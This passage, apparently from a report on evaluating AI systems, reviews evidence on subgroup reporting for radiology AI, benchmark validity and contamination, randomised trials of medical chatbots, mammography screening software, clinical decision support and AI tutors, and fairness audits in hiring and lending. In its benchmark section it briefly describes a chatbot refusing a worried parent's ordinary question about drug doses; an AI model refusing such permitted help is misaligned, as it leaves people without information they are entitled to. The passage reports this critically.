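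Missing subgroup results can hide serious faults. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 published tests of radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for groups defined by sex, age, race or ethnicity. The review also includes a formula for the worst result that an overall figure can conceal:

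*lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ the group's share of cases*

If a product finds 84% of all cases and women make up 47% of cases, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66% (1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.47) if every missed case were a woman. For a group that makes up 14% of cases, the product could miss every case in it and still find 84% overall. In the Boston sepsis data, the model caught 62% of all cases but only 35% of those in patients under 34. That group had 54 cases, so the 35% estimate is uncertain.

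Small samples limit many such comparisons. Walston's team calculated that a tuberculosis study would need about 2,800 patients to compare results by sex reliably if 10% of patients had the disease. One published study with that rate had 1,232 patients.

It is harder to establish whether thin evidence leads to worse devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But devices that include hardware are recalled much more often than software alone. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty in both estimates is far larger than the difference between them. Li's team found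 fewer early problem reports for devices with clinical testing, but called that analysis exploratory. These studies give reason to suspect that testing prevents failures, but they do not establish that it does.

The team behind the census proposes three fixed stages of testing, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Makers would test on varied recorded data before clearance, on at least 500 patients in real workflows around the time of clearance, and on at least 2,000 patients in outcome trials afterwards. This standard would be easy to enforce but would suit some devices badly. At the Boston hospitals' sepsis rate, 500 patients would include about 16 cases, too few to measure sensitivity well. For software that measures tumours on stored scans, a retrospective test at several hospitals may be enough, because the right measurement doesn't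 depend on when someone makes it. Regulators would do better to set the number of relevant cases, and to require prospective testing where timing or people's behaviour affects the result.

### Benchmarks for language models

Because an LLM can do many tasks, its makers usually report benchmark scores instead of accuracy at one task. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. The experts examined construct validity, which is how well a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and found a weakness in almost every one.

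Many of the weaknesses come from how benchmarks define what they measure. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. For example, one benchmark for "harmlessness" might give a chatbot a higher score for refusing to answer a worried parent's question about drug doses, while another might count the refusal as a harm. A hospital comparing the two scores would learn little unless it read the definitions.

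The way a benchmark's data is sampled can also limit what its results show. About 12% of the benchmarks used only data that was easy to get, and another 27% relied partly on such data. For instance, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so high marks on them don't show that a model can handle the awkward figures in a company's accounts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

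Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If two models score 86% and 84% on 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so their ranking could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models' answers question by question would give a more precise result without extra testing.

The review left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, and pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The lack of statistical testing is probably its most reliable finding, because checking whether an article reports a margin of error takes less judgement than deciding whether its definition is contested.

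#### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions it hasn't seen before, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the benchmark from its training data. It will score 30% + 0.6 × 70%, or 72%. A buyer relying on that score would expect the model to answer 72% of new questions correctly, but it would answer 60%.

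Questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, have probably leaked into training data. Models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind. Bean's team note that scores can also rise misleadingly without leaks, because developers keep the training methods that do well on a popular benchmark. They recommend keeping some questions unpublished and adding a unique string of text to the files to make leaks easier to detect. Another remedy is to generate new questions by computer.

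A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. If the answer key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98%. A difference between 97.5% and 98% may reflect errors in the key more than the models' ability. Bean and colleagues note that standard benchmarks are quickly becoming saturated.

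A saturated benchmark, like the bank's fixed set of test invoices, can still help detect whether a vendor's update has made a model worse. But a high score on it doesn't show that the model is safe for demanding work. By the rule of three, even 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 are consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.3%, which is 15 times the triage limit.

#### From benchmark rank to a particular job

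Buyers in law, medicine or finance want to know whether the model with the highest benchmark score will also be best at their work. Benchmark articles seldom help, because only 31% of those in Bean's review compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts ideas from psychological testing to examine 56 benchmarks, including whether tests of similar abilities give similar results. However, benchmarks built from the same kind of exam question can give similar results and still predict poorly how well a model will do office work.

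Suppose a law firm wants to find early-termination clauses in commercial leases. Model A scores 92% on bar-exam questions and model B scores 88%. An exam question puts all the relevant facts in one paragraph, whereas a lease may grant the right to leave on page 6 and restrict it on page 71. The firm could run both models on 100 old leases its lawyers have already analysed. If A misses 15 clauses and B misses four, B is the better choice despite its lower exam score. Private leases are also less likely than published exam questions to be in a model's training data.

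### Testing in small hospitals and firms

Local validation is harder for small organisations, which see fewer cases and may have no data scientists, but a basic check requires less than objectors usually claim. A hospital with 3,000 stays a year would have about 100 sepsis cases at the Boston rate. If the model caught 60 of them, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that catches 60% of cases from one that catches a third, as the model in the 2021 study did, but not to compare results for men and women, let alone smaller groups.

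*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that many organisations lack the resources to design their own evaluation process, and offers a standard one for outside specialists to use. It includes interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, a rubric for judging the system and how its developers built it, and a report template. The researchers tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but the process is still a prototype, and neither trial took place in a small hospital or firm. The paper calls for larger and longer studies.

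A shared service could also take over the technical work without collecting patient records. In the 2026 sepsis study, each of the four health systems analysed its own patients' data and shared only the results. Small hospitals could do the same, using code and a definition of sepsis prepared by a central team. That team could then pool the results to study groups of patients that are too small to study at any one hospital.

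Pooling can't replace the local part of the test, because the right alert threshold at Michigan was less than half the one at Emory. A small hospital would still have to run the model silently on its own patients and choose a threshold from the results. If it can't spare anyone for that, it is unlikely to have the staff to handle six false alerts for every true one.

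## What controlled trials with users and patients show

After a hospital has tuned its sepsis alert, it still has to find out whether patients do better when staff see the alerts, which it can't tell from the model's accuracy. In an invented example, 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 60 of them, 40 of whom doctors are already treating. Staff act quickly on ten of the other 20 alerts, and the faster treatment saves one life. If a better model flagged 70 patients and everything else stayed in proportion, it would still save only about one life. With six false alerts for every true one, staff would also have several hundred false alerts to answer, and other patients might wait longer as a result.

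A randomised controlled trial assigns an AI tool at random, so the groups differ in other ways only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. Simply comparing doctors who use a tool with doctors who don't is a poor way to measure its effect, because the keenest users may have been better doctors to begin with. Researchers normally analyse everyone in their original group, including people who never opened the tool, because those who do open it may be unusual. They often randomise clinicians or classrooms instead of individual patients or pupils, since a doctor who has learned something from the AI can't forget it for the next patient. Randomising by clinician or classroom requires more people, because one doctor's patients tend to have similar results.

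### Members of the public using chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

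When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as these users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

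Much of the loss happened in the conversations. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only 66% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

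Simpler tests would not have predicted these results. In several cases, the models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while participants scored below 20% in the trial. When another LLM played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and it did well on different scenarios than people did. One method the FDA is considering uses actors with a full script, but an actor might mention symptoms that a real patient would leave out.

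The participants were not ill, and most scenarios involved common conditions. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. A newer model might do better by asking the questions a doctor would ask, but more medical knowledge alone would have helped little, because the tested models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested software that assigns each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helps them find cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with the software and 52,872 to ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that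 earlier results showed the software cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%, without increasing false positives.

Those results did not show whether the software was missing dangerous cancers that two radiologists would have caught. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Their non-inferiority design, which suits a tool whose main benefit is saving work, tested whether the new method was worse than the existing one by more than a limit set in advance.

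*AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The trial showed, as it aimed to, that the software was not unacceptably worse, but it did not show that the software prevents interval cancers. The same caution applies to the 16% fall in invasive interval cancers reported in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). Sensitivity was significantly higher with the software than the 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to a summary by epocrates.

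This is strong evidence for Swedish screening, though some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. It is weaker evidence for the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the software would save less work. The results came nearly five years after the first enrolment and apply to one version of the software.

### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most of the staff who see patients are clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check each visit as the clinician types. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow mark means optional advice, and a red mark opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

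*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive the tool. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Treatment errors occurred in roughly 50% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

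The physicians who rated the visits saw only the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of how good their care was. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the pills they wanted.

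A second trial of almost the same tool made patients' health its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better in the AI group.

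The second trial suggests that a large short-term benefit is unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. A clinic could reasonably adopt such a cheap tool on this evidence, but the trial would not support a supplier's claim that it makes patients healthier.

### Why AI tutors helped more in some places than in others

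Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI reported a gain of that size from a trial in Sierra Leone, in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains in Tennessee. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain among university students similar to the one in Sierra Leone.

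| Trial | Students and use | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools; teachers used Gemini in half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD on a maths test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils behind in maths at 18 schools; Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor in remedial sessions over two years | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year in maths |
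| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | University students; AI tools that their instructors designed | Classes without the tools | +0.32 SD, mostly on supervised exams |

Pupils used the AI much more in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, teachers prepared the questions, put pupils in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards, and 69% of pupils used Gemini for at least the planned 12 hours. In Tennessee, pupils could open the tutor with a click on the exercise page. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains in Tennessee were about what Khan Academy's exercises produce without the tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports even lower use in two trials of a reading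 tutor. Without a person to encourage them, nearly half the pupils never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

The comparison groups differed too. Most Tennessee schools already used practice software in the control group's sessions, so the AI program was compared with a stronger alternative. In Sierra Leone, the control group had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. That trial measured the combined effect of Gemini, the devices, working in pairs and the redesigned lessons, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the AI. To separate the AI's effect from the software's, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave more than 6,000 pupils the same practice software with or without AI support. They concluded that AI can add value, but that its value depends on a structure that makes pupils work through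 their mistakes.

Pupils' initial skill also matters. In Sierra Leone, the benefit rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for each SD of initial skill, so a pupil one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. The Tennessee programme was for pupils who had fallen behind, so even with equally good lessons, a school there would have had little reason to expect them to gain as much as the average pupil in Sierra Leone.

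A tutor can also do harm if students let the AI do the work. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. If the experiment had counted only practice problems, unrestricted access would have looked helpful. The trial across 19 universities relied mainly on exams that students took without AI. A university should therefore test a tutor in its own courses and decide beforehand which assessment it will judge the tutor by.

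### Testing the people who check

An organisation that relies on people to catch an AI system's errors can measure how often they catch them. Reviewers can show automation bias, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did, or overcorrect for it by rejecting correct output.

The chatbot trial contains recent evidence on automation bias. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. In participants' final answers, 39% of the conditions were relevant, so participants filtered out wrong suggestions only slightly better than chance. They had no medical training, and a doctor would probably do better.

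In the second Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their choices justified in only 28% of cases, which suggests that these clinicians neglected good advice more often than they followed bad advice. But the panel had seen the AI's advice, which may have biased its judgements in the AI's favour. It also judged only 42 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate, too few to test well whether clinicians catch dangerous advice.

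Reassuring output also needs testing, because a clinician who takes it as approval can miss errors. In the first Penda study, physicians found a meaningful treatment error in 34% of the rated visits where AI Consult's final mark for treatment was green.

Oversight can be tested directly by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers correct. Suppose the exam board described earlier shows examiners the software's grades and makes 100 of them wrong by two grades. If examiners correct 55, the true share they catch is probably between 45% and 65%. If the software normally gets 2% of grades wrong, examiners would have to mark 5,000 essays to see 100 errors at that rate. Planting an error in every fifth essay reduces this to 500, but examiners would soon notice and check more carefully than usual. The board should also count the correct grades that examiners wrongly change, and compare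 the results with those of examiners who grade without seeing the software's grades. A hospital should run such a test on simulated patients, so that planted errors can't hurt anyone.

A comparison with the AI alone is also useful, because adding a human reviewer can make the results worse. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

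Some trials test an AI system together with the people who review its output. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils in five UK schools, expert tutors checked every message that Google's model drafted and could rewrite it before sending. Pupils taught this way solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose tutors worked without AI. A school that used the model without tutors could not rely on that result.

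### When a trial is worth its cost

The size a trial needs depends heavily on how common the outcome is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, Penda would need about 10,800 patients in each group, and more because it randomises clinicians. Detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 50% would take about 800 visits in each group. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer than treatment failures, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on them could take more than 100,000 patients. The team decided not to extend its trial that far.

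Researchers therefore often measure errors instead of patients' health. This is reasonable when other evidence closely links the error to harm, as when a patient is given a drug they are allergic to. A broad rating of treatment quality is less convincing evidence. Such ratings improved in both Kenyan studies, but neither showed a benefit to patients.

A full trial is most worthwhile when a wrong decision could cause serious harm, when the result depends on how people respond to the system, and when experts can't confidently predict whether it will help. Emergency triage and medical chatbots for the public meet all three conditions, and the mail sorter meets none. Exam grading falls in between. The board can check grades against those of expert examiners without a trial, but it needs the oversight test if examiners are supposed to correct the software's grades.

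Critics of trials fairly point out that a slow study may evaluate a product nobody uses any more. But releasing a product without a trial still exposes people to its unknown effects, and makes those effects harder to measure. If a university gives every student an AI tutor at once and grades fall, it can't tell whether the tutor or a harder exam was responsible, because it has no comparison group.

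A staged rollout avoids much of the cost, because the organisation has to introduce the system gradually anyway. Penda first audited 100 cases from an earlier version of its tool. It then gave the new version to a random half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest, recording the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, clinicians with the tool resolved hardly more red alerts than those without it. Penda found that the software was slow when many people used it at once, so it fixed the problem and coached the clinicians. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. A hospital could introduce a sepsis alert on three randomly chosen wards each month. It could then compare wards with and without the alert in the same month, so that a winter rise in infections isn't mistaken for an effect of the alert. Staged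 rollouts work for systems that have passed silent testing and whose early failures staff can detect and stop.

In a crossover design, the same people work both with and without the system, in random order. Each person serves as their own comparison, so the test needs fewer people. This design would suit the law firm's search for lease clauses, with each lawyer using the AI on half the leases. It would be a poor fit for AI Consult because users learned from the tool, so a later period without it would still have shown some of its effect. During the first study, the share of their visits in which the AI's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

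Another design compares two plans for the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used it at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinic examined the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This design gives results quickly, and differences between patients can't explain them. But a patient can receive only one treatment, so the design can't show which plan would have led to better health.

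### Applying a result to an updated model

MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of its software, and both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". In Google's Sierra Leone trial, by contrast, pupils switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. Google's team wanted to test the product as schools would use it, with whatever version was current, and argued that short trials give teachers answers in time to act on them. That approach makes sense for a school deciding whether to adopt Gemini, but it gives little assurance about the next update because the trial can't separate the two models' effects.

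How much of a trial's result still applies after a software update depends on which step the update changes. If a new version of the mammography software only ranks scans differently, its maker could run it on stored scans from the trial, where researchers know which women later developed interval cancers. If the new version sends those women's scans to two radiologists at least as often as the old one did, without sending many more scans overall, much of the original evidence should still apply. If it also marks suspicious areas differently, it would be sensible to add a short crossover test with radiologists, because they may respond differently to the new marks and a test on stored scans can't show that.

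For products that change every few months, an organisation can keep randomising a small share of users. Similarly, *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and adds new AI tutors as they become available. Researchers should compare each new tutor's students only with others who joined in the same period, since later students may be better prepared. A hospital can test each software update by giving it to a random half of its wards a few weeks before the rest.

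An organisation needs a new trial when the system's role changes, even if the model has improved. The MASAI results would not justify letting the software clear mammograms that no radiologist has read. The Kenyan results would not justify offering AI Consult directly to patients, who could not examine themselves or judge its warnings as a clinician could.

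## Fairness tests and bias audits in hiring and lending

Most of the trials above report an average effect, whereas fairness tests compare groups of people. These tests have long been used in hiring and lending, where the law on such comparisons is decades older than the AI now making the decisions.

### Three ways to compare groups

The selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer interviews 60 of 200 men (30%) and 20 of 100 women (20%), the ratio for women is 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, part of the US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. Investigators could still act on a smaller gap if the statistical evidence was strong, or disregard a larger one based on only a few applicants.

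The ratio needs only a count of who applied and who got through, but it can mislead. If a filter passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, even though it rejects women five times as often as men. Ratios also multiply across stages, so two stages with a ratio of 0.85 each give 0.72 overall.

The other two measures compare predictions with what happened. Equal error rates means that every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Equal predictive value means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group.

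### Why the measures conflict

The dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending tool, was about the last two measures. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found that the tool had roughly equal predictive value when courts treated scores of 4 or more as high-risk, and also at higher cut-offs. Its error rates were unequal at every cut-off. The earlier arithmetic on reoffending illustrates why, and Chouldechova gives the general rule, an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

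*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who actually have the predicted outcome. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant its model predicts will default. As in the invented reoffending example, the base rates are 50% and 20%, here for default in two groups of applicants. In both groups, 80% of refusals are correct (PPV 0.8) and the model misses 20% of defaulters (FNR 0.2).

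| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 400 | 160 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 80% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. The ratio of approval rates is 0.63, so the model would also fail the four-fifths rule.

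The lender could cut group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of its refusals correct, but it would have to lend to 400 of the 500 people who will default, instead of 100. To reach a ratio of 0.8, it would have to approve 140 more people in group A. If the model can't rank the refused applicants any more finely, 112 of those 140 would default, which would hurt them as well as the lender. Even a perfect model, which refused everyone who would default and no one else, would leave the ratio at 0.63.

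Base rates also depend on how people have been treated. If lenders have charged group A higher interest, some of its defaults happened because the loans cost more. The cause doesn't change the arithmetic, but it affects whether anyone should accept the result.

US law also limits how employers can correct a gap between groups. The usual way to equalise error rates is to set a different cut-off for each group, but federal law has forbidden employers to do that with test scores since 1991. An employer that finds a gap has to change what the tool measures or how it uses the tool for everyone.

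### Choosing a measure by what the decision does

The best guide to which measure matters is what a wrong decision does to the person.

An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can't calculate a false positive rate, but it can compare the selection rates of different groups. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its effects, which lawyers call disparate impact. Once a worker shows a substantial gap, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by pointing to an equally good alternative with a smaller gap. The ratio of selection rates therefore serves as a trigger for a closer look. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity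 Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, focuses on whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

In lending, wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly approving one can both hurt the applicant. A reliable borrower who can't get a car loan may lose a job, and an approved borrower who can't repay ends up with debts and a bad credit record. Lenders also use scores to set interest rates, so a given score should correspond to the same default risk in each group. This suggests testing whether scores are calibrated in each group and comparing, across groups, how often people who would have repaid are refused, although lenders can only estimate those refusal rates.

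Lenders also have less data to test with. US rules require them to ask about race and sex for most home loans and generally forbid them from asking for other credit. People who test car loans for bias therefore guess an applicant's race from surname and address, and wrong guesses shrink the measured gap. If guesses in the example above were right 80% of the time, the ratio would appear to be 0.76 instead of 0.63.

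In welfare fraud detection, by contrast, the system flags people for investigation, so the main harm falls on honest claimants and the false positive rate matters most. In 2025 MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud detection model. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often. The city reweighted the training data, which nearly removed the difference in tests. A single fairness test on recorded data would have missed the bias that then appeared in a live pilot, where the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city dropped the model after the pilot.

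| | Hiring (US) | Lending (US) | Welfare benefits (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the law implies | Selection rates, then proof that the practice fits the job | For home loans, gaps in outcomes and the business reason for them; for other credit, federal rules now look only for intentional discrimination | None named; the provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination |
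| May testers collect protected data? | Yes, if applicants volunteer it | Required for most home loans, generally forbidden for other credit | Only under strict conditions |
| Who must test? | No general federal duty; in New York City, an independent auditor | The lender, with no prescribed test | The provider, from December 2027; the authority must also assess the effect on fundamental rights |

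Vendors of hiring software may be liable for its discriminatory effects. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a disparate-impact claim against the company that supplied the screening software, as well as the employers that used it.

### How US policy changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) followed a year later with a rule on lending. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, compares the old and new wording. The regulation had accepted an "effects test" since 1977, but since 21 July 2026 it has said that no such test applies under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender still breaks the rule if it designs or applies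 neutral criteria as proxies for race or another protected trait, intending to favour or disfavour people.

That condition is poorly suited to machine learning. A model can learn that a certain mix of postcode and shopping habits, which may correlate closely with race, predicts default. Because nobody intended this, the new rule would probably not cover it.

The CFPB's reason, according to KPMG (2026), is that the Act's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to an action's effects. The NCLC replies that the Supreme Court read the same phrase in employment law to include effects in 1971, that Congress modelled the lending law on that decision, and that regulators of both parties accepted that reading for half a century. Courts will have to settle the dispute. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending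 Protections*, announced a second suit in Massachusetts in October by the National Urban League and a group of community developers.

Until then, lenders' duties depend on the product. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and that law still applies to mortgages. For the bank described earlier, federal law on unintended effects would cover the $20 billion mortgage portfolio but not the $20 million car-loan program. State law might cover the car loans, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. Although its federal regulator no longer gives it a reason to test every product, a lender that operates nationally still has good reason to do so because of state law.

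Employment rules changed later. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's proposal to drop the 1978 guidelines had gone to the White House for review. On 8 December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, because that liability is in the statute and only Congress can remove it. But employers have lost an official rule of thumb for judging when a gap in selection rates is large enough to worry about.

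The same day, the commission ended a 60-year-old requirement for large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that Andrea Lucas, the chair, argued that companies had used the figures to make hiring decisions by race and sex, which is illegal. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and would make it harder to prove. The risk Lucas described is real, but she also told NPR that only a company's lawyers and human-resources staff should see such data, and restricting access in this way would deal with much of the problem without losing the figures. Employers can still calculate selection ratios for their hiring tools, because the reports covered employees rather than applicants, but investigators have lost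 a quick way to decide which employers to look at.

### What happened when New York City made audits compulsory

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The rules reproduced with City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) require the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating this law.

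*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined the law from a job seeker's perspective. For the study, 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, weights it above every other criterion, or lets it override the others. An employer whose recruiters glance at a score before reading the CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, and need not tell anyone. Wright's team coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

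Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because employers choose which audits to publish and have the most to lose from a bad one. An employer with a bad result could avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or by taking a lawyer's advice that the tool was out of scope.

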